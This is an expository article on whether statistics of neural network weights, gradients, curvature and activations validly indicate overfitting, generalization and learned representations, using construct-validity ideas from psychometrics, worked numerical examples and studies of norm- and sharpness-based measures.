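# Using neural network weights, gradients and activations as indicators of overfitting, generalization and learned representations

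## Internal measurements, the concepts they stand for, and tests of validity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every weight and intermediate result exactly, but no single recorded value shows whether the network has memorized its examples or found a pattern that carries over to new ones, which features of its input it uses, or how well it will perform after another week of training. Researchers have therefore proposed statistics of the weights, gradients and activations as signs of these properties. The total size of the weights, for instance, has long been considered a possible sign of memorization. A statistic that worked would remove the need for the fresh data that a direct test requires, and it might reveal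 a problem before a direct test could.

### One small network

The smallest example with all the relevant parts has one input x, two weights, and the formula f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and x = 1, then the intermediate value, which researchers call an activation, is ReLU(1) = 1. The output is 2 × 1 = 2.

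Suppose the network outputs 2 and the target, or correct answer, is 1. The loss is a number that grows with the error. Here it is half the squared error, ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. In a real training run, the loss is an average over many examples.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For w₁ the rate is the error times w₂ times x, which is 2. For w₂ it is the error times the activation, which is 1. The gradient is therefore (2, 1), and its length, or norm, is √5, about 2.24. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly subtracts the gradient times a small number, called the learning rate, from the weights. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

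Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. The Hessian is a square table of these rates, with a row and a column for every weight. In the small network, its diagonal entries are w₂² = 4 and w₁² = 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 3. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, is 5. At a point where training has converged, a large trace means that small random changes to the weights raise the loss a lot on average. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers more or less have to work with summaries such as norms, traces and largest eigenvalues.

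### Constructs and indicators

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with mental tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For example, proneness to anxiety is a construct that psychologists infer from questionnaire answers. In a neural network, a construct is a property that researchers must infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. An indicator is a number computed from the network's internals and proposed as evidence about a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the indicator as evidence about that construct.

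Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to machine learning and warned that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing. Their simplest example is income as a measure of socioeconomic status. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests, but a researcher who has *defined* status as income cannot detect the error. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on measuring social concepts from text, makes the related point that a definition cannot replace empirical validation. Researchers therefore need evidence that a statistic called "complexity" or "memorization score" measures what its name suggests.

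Most of the indicators in this field are meant to measure overfitting. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new data. Researchers usually measure this by the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the gap for classifiers as the error rate over the whole data distribution minus the error rate on the training set.

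The generalization gap is closely related to overfitting, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how well a network performs. A network with no errors on its training data and 10% errors on new data has a gap of 10 points. Another with 30% errors on its training data and 31% on new data has a gap of 1 point but performs much worse. An indicator can therefore track the gap accurately and still be a poor guide to which network to use.

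Learned representations are harder to measure. Researchers can record a network's activations directly, but they have to infer from them that the network represents, for example, whether a scene is indoors. The classic tool for this inference is the probe, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes as a simple function, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some human-interpretable fact from the activations. Probes are kept simple because a sufficiently powerful one could compute the fact itself, even if the network doesn't represent it.

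With plenty of held-out data, a researcher can estimate the generalization gap closely and compare an indicator against that estimate. Researchers have no such standard for a learned representation. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about this second situation, in which no single outside criterion is fully adequate and support has to come from many partial checks. They called the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network, and they thought a construct without one could not be validated.

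### Association, forecast and cause

A claim like "large weights indicate overfitting" can mean several things. It can mean that, among the networks studied, those with larger weights currently have larger generalization gaps. It can be a forecast that networks with large weights early in training will have large gaps at the end. Or it can be a causal claim that the size of the weights produces the gap, so shrinking the weights would shrink the gap.

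An internal measurement may be associated with the generalization gap, forecast it, or cause it, and each claim needs different evidence. To show an association, it is enough to measure both on a collection of networks at one moment. A forecast requires measuring the indicator early and checking the prediction later, on runs that were not used to choose the indicator. A causal claim requires changing the indicator and observing the effect on the gap. Establishing one claim does not establish the others. For example, a statistic that moves only after the gap has opened is associated with the gap but cannot forecast it. Jiang and colleagues describe a common kind of association without causation, in which a training setting such as the batch size separately lowers the measure and the gap, while the measure itself has no effect on the gap.

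How much this matters depends on how the indicator is used. Choosing among finished networks requires only the association. Stopping a bad run early requires the forecast, but not an explanation of why it holds. Adding a penalty on the indicator to the training procedure relies on the causal claim.

Cronbach and Meehl made the same distinction with an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But a claim that the test measures anxiety proneness must be defended against other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Their imagined evidence against that alternative includes a correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and a lack of correlation with factors such as social class and vocational aims.

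### Rank correlation

Most of the evidence on associations consists of rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings of the same models agree. They range from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Four hypothetical networks are enough to illustrate the calculation.

| Network | Indicator | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 4 |
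| D | 40 | 9 |

Four networks form six pairs. In five of them, the network with the higher indicator also has the larger gap. The exception is B and C, where C has the higher indicator but the smaller gap. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the ranks, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 for the indicator and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the gap, and equals 0.8. The two coefficients usually have the same sign, but a tau value can't be compared directly with a rho value.

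Tau depends only on rank order, so it would still be 0.67 if D's gap were 90 points, or if the indicator were replaced by its square or logarithm. A high tau is also more likely to occur by chance when there are few networks. Of the 24 possible orderings of four networks, four give a tau of 0.67 or more, so an indicator unrelated to the gap would score this high one time in six.

### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

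Convergent validity is agreement between different measurements of the same construct. For example, an overfitting indicator computed from the weights and another computed from the activations should rank the same networks in roughly the same order. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the methods be independent, because every score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. By that standard, agreement between the trace and the largest eigenvalue of one Hessian is weak evidence, since both summarize the same matrix. Jacobs and Wallach also warn about comparisons with unvalidated measures. Scores for the risk of reoffending that all use arrests as a proxy for crimes will agree with one another and share the errors that proxy introduces.

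A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with things it shouldn't correlate with. If an indicator of overfitting ranks networks more accurately by width than by generalization gap, it is probably an indicator of width. Campbell and Fiske illustrated a failure of discriminant validity with data that R. L. Thorndike collected in 1936 on a test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with each other at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly with a subtest of ordinary mental alertness that used a similar kind of task (0.31, 0.48 and 0.47). The data therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was distinct from mental alertness.

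The same failure occurs in current machine learning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark its makers present as a measure of social bias, was more like the rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than those from the other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

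Deciding how large an unintended correlation must be before it counts against a measure is a matter of judgement. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) aims to replace that judgement with a statistical test modelled on placebo controls. The evaluator names in advance an outcome the algorithm should not predict, then tests whether the algorithm predicts the intended outcome measurably better. In an application to admissions, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not with respect to race. The test is for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, so it does not carry over directly to a weight norm, but the same logic applies, and comparing an overfitting indicator with network width or training time serves as a placebo control.

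Predictive validity, in Cronbach and Meehl's usage, is the correlation between a measurement and a criterion obtained later. A gradient statistic from the tenth pass through the data has predictive validity if it predicts how runs will rank in test accuracy after the hundredth. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more broadly, for how well a measurement predicts any relevant property that did not go into it, whether that property comes earlier or later. They also stress that predictive validity concerns a measurement's usefulness more than its meaning.

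Tests of validity assume that the measurement is repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a teacher in New York whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, probably because the score was unreliable rather than because the teacher had changed so much. Gradient statistics can have the same problem, since their values depend on which examples are in the random batch used to compute them. Even a repeatable measure with good correlations is valid only to a degree, and both the psychologists of the 1950s and Jacobs and Wallach reject treating validity as a yes-or-no property.

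### Invariance: one function, two sets of weights

Analyzing how an indicator is calculated can sometimes show, before anyone collects data, that it doesn't measure the intended concept. Cronbach and Meehl noted that "mathematical analysis of scoring procedures may provide important negative evidence on construct validity". Their example was a family of empathy tests in which a judge predicts how another person will answer a questionnaire. Analysis of the scoring formula showed that the result depended on how the judge tends to perceive people in general, so it could not be evidence of sensitivity to a particular person.

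Some changes to a neural network's weights leave the function it computes unchanged. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they have the same errors on every dataset and the same generalization gap, so a measure of the gap should give them the same value. Checking whether it does is called the test of invariance, and for many popular measures it can be done by hand.

For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), so multiplying w₁ by α and dividing w₂ by α leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. With α = 10, the small network's weights change from (1, 2) to (10, 0.2). Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues call two such settings of the weights observationally equivalent in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017).

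| Quantity | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (10, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation | 1 | 10 |
| Squared weight norm | 5 | 100.04 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (0.2, 10) |
| Gradient norm | 2.24 | 10.0 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | 4 and 1 | 0.04 and 100 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 5 | 100.04 |

The arithmetic follows a general rule, which Dinh and colleagues derive by differentiating L(w₁, w₂) = L(αw₁, w₂/α), where L is the loss. The gradient entries shrink by a factor of α for the enlarged layer and grow by α for the reduced one. The diagonal entries of the Hessian change in the same directions, but by a factor of α². (The squared weight norm and the trace are equal in the table only because the input is 1.) α can be larger than 10. Along the curve of weights with w₁w₂ = 2, the trace has its minimum of 4 at w₁ = w₂ = √2 and grows without limit in both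 directions. Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling to argue against the idea that flat regions of the loss explain good generalization.

Activations are no more reliable than weights, because they too can change while the network's output stays the same. Rescaling, for example, can take an inner value from 1 to 10 without affecting the output. In wider networks, activations can differ by much more than scale. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their activations. They prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations in only three ways: adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them.

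Rescaling is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue others in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. If two consecutive layers have no ReLU between them, one can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse. Attention, the central component of the transformer networks behind today's language models, allows the same change to the two weight matrices it multiplies together to decide which parts of the input to combine. The data can also allow weights to change without affecting the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that ignores certain pixels, whose weights for those pixels can take any value.

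### Normalized layers

Many networks contain layers that standardize intermediate values, and these have a different symmetry. Batch normalization, the best-known version, takes the values that a unit produces over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number c, the values, their mean and their standard deviation are all multiplied by c. The factor cancels, so the normalized values stay the same without any change to other layers.

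If multiplying the weights w by a positive constant c doesn't change the function a network computes, then its loss L satisfies L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient. Multiplying the weights by c therefore divides the gradient by c. For example, multiplying the weights by 10 reduces a gradient norm of 3 to 0.3 and makes the curvature a hundred times smaller. Someone who took a small gradient norm as a sign that training had nearly converged would conclude that the network with larger weights was much closer to convergence, although both networks compute the same function.

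The scale of these weights does affect how they train. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that under plain SGD the effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by the squared norm of the weights. If the weights are C times as large, their gradients are C times as small, so each step changes the weights' direction by 1/C² as much. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that multiplying the initial weights by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C².

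### What a failure of invariance proves

The small network can compute the same function with a squared norm of 5 or 100.04, so the raw norm does not depend on behaviour alone. Rescaling can also give any two ReLU networks with nonzero layers the same sufficiently large norm without changing their functions. A formula that predicted the generalization gap from the norm alone would have to assign both networks the same gap, even if their real gaps differed, so no such formula exists. The same argument applies to the trace of the Hessian wherever rescaling can raise it arbitrarily.

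The four invented networks show how this damages a correlation. Suppose their indicator is the squared weight norm, and somebody rescales the layers of A until its norm is 50. A still has the smallest gap but now has the highest indicator, so tau falls from 0.67 to −0.33, even though all four networks' predictions are unchanged.

Networks are not normally rescaled after training, so the raw norm may still correlate with the generalization gap among the networks that training produces. This has to be tested empirically, but there are reasons to think that training visits only a small part of each curve of equivalent weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves, at every hidden unit, the squared norm of the outgoing weights minus that of the incoming weights. In the small network, this difference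 is 3 at (1, 2) and −99.96 at (10, 0.2), so this idealized training can never move from one to the other. Training that starts from small weights keeps the layers close to balanced.

The conservation law holds only for activation functions that, like ReLU, scale in proportion to their input. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the amount by which other functions break it. The law also does not hold exactly under SGD, because the steps are finite and noisy, although the noise may favour balance. *Learning the identity* (2026), a case study of how SGD selects among equivalent settings of the weights, considers a quantity proportional to the expected squared gradient norm. At a local minimum of this quantity among the equivalent settings, the expected squared gradient norm is the same in every layer. In the small network, the corresponding point is w₁ = w₂ =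 √2, far from (10, 0.2).

A measure can fail the invariance test and still be informative in practice. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures. Those based on sharpness, the rise in the loss under small changes to the weights, did best overall, even though Dinh and colleagues had aimed their argument at sharpness measures two years earlier. Both results are right, because Dinh and colleagues considered all possible weights, while Jiang and colleagues tested only weights that common training procedures find.

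Raw weight values can support claims about how a network will train, even where they cannot support claims about its present behaviour. For example, networks with weights (1, 2) and (10, 0.2) behave identically, and both output 2. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the first network's weights to (0.98, 1.99) and its output to 1.95. The same step moves the second network's weights to (9.998, 0.1) and its output to 1.00, almost exactly the target.

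Passing the rescaling test is even weaker evidence about a measure's validity than failing it. The product w₁w₂ and the output at x = 1 pass because they equal 2 in both settings, but neither indicates whether the network overfits. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that sharpness measures can all be invariant to rescaling and still differ in how well they track generalization.

### Intervention

The remaining test is to change the indicator deliberately and see whether the construct changes too. Cronbach and Meehl use coaching as an example. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test was measuring something real about intellectual functioning. If only the score rises, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. Rescaling the network is like coaching that raises only the score, because it increases the squared norm from 5 to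 100.04 without changing the generalization gap. This refutes the claim that the raw norm itself produces the gap, but not the claim that a related measure unaffected by rescaling does.

Interventions during training give less clear evidence. One can add the indicator to the loss as a penalty, so that training pushes it down, and see whether generalization improves. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons to distrust a negative result. The penalty may make the loss so much harder to minimize that training never lowers the indicator. The optimizer may also already favour solutions with a low value of the indicator, so that an explicit penalty adds little even if the causal claim is true. Researchers cannot remove that preference to create a proper control group. A positive result is also uncertain, because a penalty usually changes other properties of the network that could explain the improvement.

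Researchers can intervene more directly to test learned representations. A probe that predicts "indoors" from the activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find out, researchers alter the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as it would if the scene were outdoors. If the output stays the same, the rest of the network does not use what the probe found.

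## Weight size as a sign of overfitting

The belief that large weights indicate overfitting comes from linear models, where it is easy to justify. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If two examples lie 0.1 apart and the vector of weights has length 1, their outputs can differ by at most 0.1. A model that memorizes noisy labels has to give very different outputs for similar examples, which requires large weights. Limiting the size of the weights therefore rules out many of the functions that could fit noise.

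Learning theory gives upper bounds on the generalization gap that depend on weight size. For linear regression with d inputs and n training examples, the expected gap is at most a constant times r√(ln d)/√n, where r is a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, so doubling r doubles the bound. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) lists this result alongside later versions for neural networks. Most norm-based bounds still grow with the product of the layers' weight norms, according to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026).

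Training practice also supports a link between large weights and overfitting. Weight decay, a standard part of training, adds a penalty on weight size to the loss and often improves performance on new data. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, write the penalized loss as L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before subtracting the usual gradient term. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this multiplication shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. Weight decay can also lead to grokking, in which performance on new data improves long after the network has fitted its training examples.

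*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to connect small weights with simple functions. It considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proved that, as K grows, the smallest weight norm with which such a transformer can compute the function becomes proportional to K/log K (for the ordinary norm, this holds for its square). The theorem does not cover which weights training finds, so a trained network may have a much larger norm than its function needs.

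### Norms, distances and paths

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The overall weight norm applies the same calculation to all layers together. Distance from initialization is the norm of the difference between the final weights and the random weights that training started from. To compute the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and combines the products.

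A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output has four paths from input to output. Suppose the first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight 1. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 2, 4, 3 and −1. The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products, which is 10. The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √30, or about 5.48.

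The path norm of a plain ReLU network can be computed without listing every path, which matters because the number of paths grows rapidly with depth. One can square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root. In the example here, the hidden units get 1 + 4 = 5 and 9 + 1 = 10, and the output is 4 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 30, so the path norm is √30 ≈ 5.5.

The table shows the effect of multiplying incoming weights by 10 and dividing the matching outgoing weights by 10, which leaves the function unchanged. The distances are measured from assumed starting weights of 1 and 1 into the first hidden unit, 1 and −1 into the second, and 1 out of each.

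| Measure | Original | First hidden unit rescaled | Whole layer rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weight norm | 4.47 | 22.6 | 38.7 |
| Distance from initialization | 2.45 | 21.1 | 37.0 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 8.66 | 23.0 | 8.66 |
| L2 path norm | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

Only the path norm is unaffected by either change. Gonon and colleagues also point out that the product of layer norms can be arbitrarily large while the path norm is zero. This happens if one hidden unit has large incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and another has zero incoming weights and large outgoing weights. No signal passes from input to output, so the output is always zero, but the product counts both sets of large weights.

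The path norm also restores the argument from linear models. Gonon and colleagues prove that a network's output cannot change by more than its L1 path norm times the largest change in any input. In practice this limit can be very high. They computed an L1 path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. Their generalization bound would be informative if the norm were about 10 or less.

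A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly by how well they generalize, but the evidence for this is mixed. Deleting small weights from ResNet-18 over 19 rounds of pruning and retraining lowered its path norm to about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on new images than the original, which is consistent with a correct ranking. But among ready-made ResNets, the L2 path norm rose from about 250 with 18 layers to 8.9 × 10¹⁰ with 152, even though adding layers often improves generalization.

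### Norms that grow with more data

More training data normally reduces overfitting, so an indicator of overfitting should fall as the training set grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that distance from initialization rises instead. They had recommended this measure two years earlier because, unlike the overall norm of the weights, it does not grow with the network's width.

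Five-layer networks were trained on different numbers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using SGD with one example per step. Training stopped when, for 99% of the training examples, the score for the correct class exceeded every other score by a margin of at least 10. Because all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, their test error nearly equaled the generalization gap.

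The test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the weights' distance from initialization grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The bounds multiply a distance of this kind by the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer's matrix can lengthen a vector), then divide by the margin and by √m. The numerator grew faster than √m, so the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its value and made the bounds almost five times as large.

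The distance also grew with m under a squared-error loss, which suggests that the growth was not just an effect of using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow, which can push the weights towards infinity, but squared error does not. Batch size mattered more than the choice of loss. With 32 examples per step, the bounds did fall, as m^−0.23, but the exponent was only about half that of the test error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but bounds around two orders of magnitude larger.

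Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, a method that sets one limit on the gap between training and test error for a whole set of networks. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier whose inputs contain a small useful part and many coordinates of pure noise. Training adds up the noise from every example, so the noise weights grow with the amount of data. On a new input, the effects of these weights nearly cancel, and the classifier is almost always right. But if the noise in every training example is reversed, the classifier gets all of them wrong, even though the reversed dataset was just as likely as the original. A limit that covers both datasets therefore has to be close to 100%. The argument explains how a classifier can have large, useless weights and still generalize. It does not rule out better behaviour under weight decay, which these experiments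 did not use.

### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether norm-based measures stay stable when a change in training barely affects performance. Their main test case was ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They chose the path norm because many researchers consider it the strongest norm-based measure.

They trained on between 100 and 50,000 pictures. Under SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the same learning rate gave path norms near 0.1 that went up and down. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought them back to between 100,000 and a million, followed by a fall of four orders of magnitude. The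 test error was similar in all three cases. (Some of the fall is built in, since their version of the path norm divides by the square root of the number of examples. That alone accounts for a factor of about 22.)

The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. With SGD, accuracy reached 100% after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then declined slowly from around 500. With Adam at 0.01, this took about 114 passes, and the path norm, which had been rising from 0.01 towards 1, kept rising. A rising norm late in training may therefore mean that the outputs are growing in scale rather than that overfitting has begun.

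Corrupted labels provide a more direct test, because a network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. Zhang and Louis trained networks on 10,000 images using SGD with momentum and corrupted a growing share of the labels. The path norm rose with the share of corrupted labels at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001. Adam produced a similar reversal.

One study compared many measures by training three architectures on two datasets, using 28 combinations of optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule, with eight random seeds for each. In a typical pair of networks with test errors within one percentage point of each other, the larger path norm was 2.9 times the smaller. The ratio was 4.1 for distance from initialization and 2.4 for the overall weight norm. Differences in training settings accounted for much of this spread. The spread is a flawed way to score a measure, because taking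 the measure's square root halves its spread on the study's logarithmic scale without changing how it ranks networks. The score also ignores how much the measure differs between good and bad networks, and a threefold spread would matter little if that difference were a thousandfold.

### Stable measures that miss the data

Some measures change less with the optimizer but fail in other ways. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a network with random noise added to its weights. One widely used PAC-Bayes measure is, apart from small terms, the weight norm divided by the size of the noise and by the square root of the number of examples. Zhang and Louis calculated it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Test error is lowest and falls fastest with more data on MNIST, and is highest and falls slowest on CIFAR-10, but the PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly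 the same curve for all three datasets, under both Adam and SGD.

A bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020 did separate them. It depends on the probability P that the architecture would fit the training labels if its weights were random, and it uses no trained weights. For n examples, the error ε satisfies, apart from small terms, −ln(1 − ε) < ln(1/P)/(n − 1). If n is 10,000 and P is e^−2000, the right-hand side is about 0.2 and the error is below roughly 18%. Harder or more corrupted labels are less likely to arise from random weights, so P is smaller and the bound is higher. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound put the datasets in the right order and followed the slopes of their error curves.

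In another test, Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of MNIST images. When every image was rearranged in the same way, a fully connected network still had about 3% error, and the bound stayed at 0.142. When the training and test images were rearranged in unrelated ways, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 0.532. In this second case, the path norm ranged from 0.105 to 6.632 depending on the optimizer and stopping rule, and some of those values were lower than for networks with low error.

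The function-space bound is stable because it ignores most of what happens in training. Two networks with the same architecture and training data get the same value, even if one has overfitted more than the other. The calculation approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes its behaviour at infinite width, so it doesn't account for how the network learns new features. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may not resemble the deployed network. Zhang and Louis acknowledge these limits and use the bound as a calibration tool. It is good evidence of how hard a dataset is for an architecture, but it can't replace an indicator for a particular trained network.

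### Two training schedules, one predictor

Rescaling by hand can produce weights that training might never reach. Zhang and Louis partly addressed this limitation by proving that two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while their weights become increasingly different in size. Their proof extends earlier work by Li and Arora and applies to networks whose function doesn't change when all their trained weights are scaled up by the same factor, a property that normalization layers can provide.

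The idea is easiest to follow without momentum. An ordinary run moves from weights θ to (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ). Suppose that a parallel run has weights s times as large. It computes the same function, but its gradient is s times smaller. To make its next weights sc times as large as the ordinary run's, for some c slightly above 1, the parallel run needs two adjustments:

- It multiplies its current weights by c(1 − ηλ) instead of 1 − ηλ, which amounts to weaker weight decay.
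- It uses a learning rate of s²cη. One factor of s makes up for the smaller gradient, and the other matches the larger weights.

Both runs then have weights that point in the same direction, so they make the same predictions. Each repetition of the step multiplies the ratio between the two runs' weight sizes by c and the learning rate by c². With c = 1.001, one run's weights are about 22,000 times as large as the other's after 10,000 steps. Zhang and Louis prove the result for SGD with momentum, where the formulas are longer.

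They tried the schedule on MNIST with a fully connected network that normalizes after each hidden layer. They froze the last layer because its output isn't normalized. The test error barely changed as they increased the growth factor, while the PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude. So the path norm, which doesn't change when ReLU units are rescaled, can still fail to track test error when normalization adds a different symmetry. Few people train with exponentially growing learning rates, but the proof shows that weights reached by training need not have a meaningful size.

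Normalization also weakens the argument from weight decay. In normalized layers, smaller weights do not mean a simpler function, and van Laarhoven showed that shrinking them raises the effective learning rate. Weight decay can therefore improve generalization in these layers even if the weight norm does not indicate overfitting.

### Norms within a fixed recipe

Most of these comparisons may be irrelevant to someone who always uses the same architecture and optimizer. There is some support for this in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018), where a bound based on the ordinary path norm followed the generalization gap well in small networks, though less well as width and depth increased. Differences between optimizers may also be real. Zhang and Louis agree that an optimizer can change the learned function and that a good measure should reflect this. They suggest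 comparing networks at matched points, such as when each first reaches 100% training accuracy, which at least removes later drift.

But fixing the architecture and optimizer is not enough. Nagarajan and Kolter held both constant, along with the learning rate, batch size and stopping rule, and the norms still moved the wrong way when the amount of data changed. The reply is defensible only if the amount of data is fixed too, so that the runs differ in something like label quality. Even then, engineers need earlier runs with a known generalization gap to tell whether a high norm is a good or bad sign. For example, if an engineer learned from SGD runs at a learning rate of 0.1 that a high path norm means bad labels, and then applied that rule to runs at 0.001, they would mistake the cleanest datasets for the corrupted ones.

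## Flatness of the loss and generalization

Training usually brings a network close to a minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Minima differ in sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to generalize better, and experiments have supported this idea more than the idea that networks with small weights generalize better.

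### Definitions of sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest increase in the training loss L from changing the weights w by any vector δ of length at most ρ, or max L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. Average-case sharpness is the average increase from adding random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight. Some researchers instead use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

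The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for small ρ the worst-case rise in loss is about ½ρ²λmax and the average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose networks P and Q each have 100 weights. P has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all others, while Q has a curvature of 10 in all 100 directions. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.5 for P and 0.05 for Q, but the average rise is 0.5 for P and 5 for Q.

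Many large networks stop training well before they reach a minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that worst-case sharpness in these networks depends mainly on the size of the gradient. It therefore measures the slope of the loss, whereas in a fully trained network it measures curvature.

### Why flat minima might generalize

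The usual argument for why flat minima generalize better is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Suppose the minimum of the test loss lies 0.1 away from the trained weights in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 5, the test loss at the trained weights is ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.025 above its minimum. If the curvature is 100, the test loss is 0.5 above its minimum. The argument assumes that new data shift the loss without changing its shape or height, and that the shift is about the same distance at flat and sharp minima.

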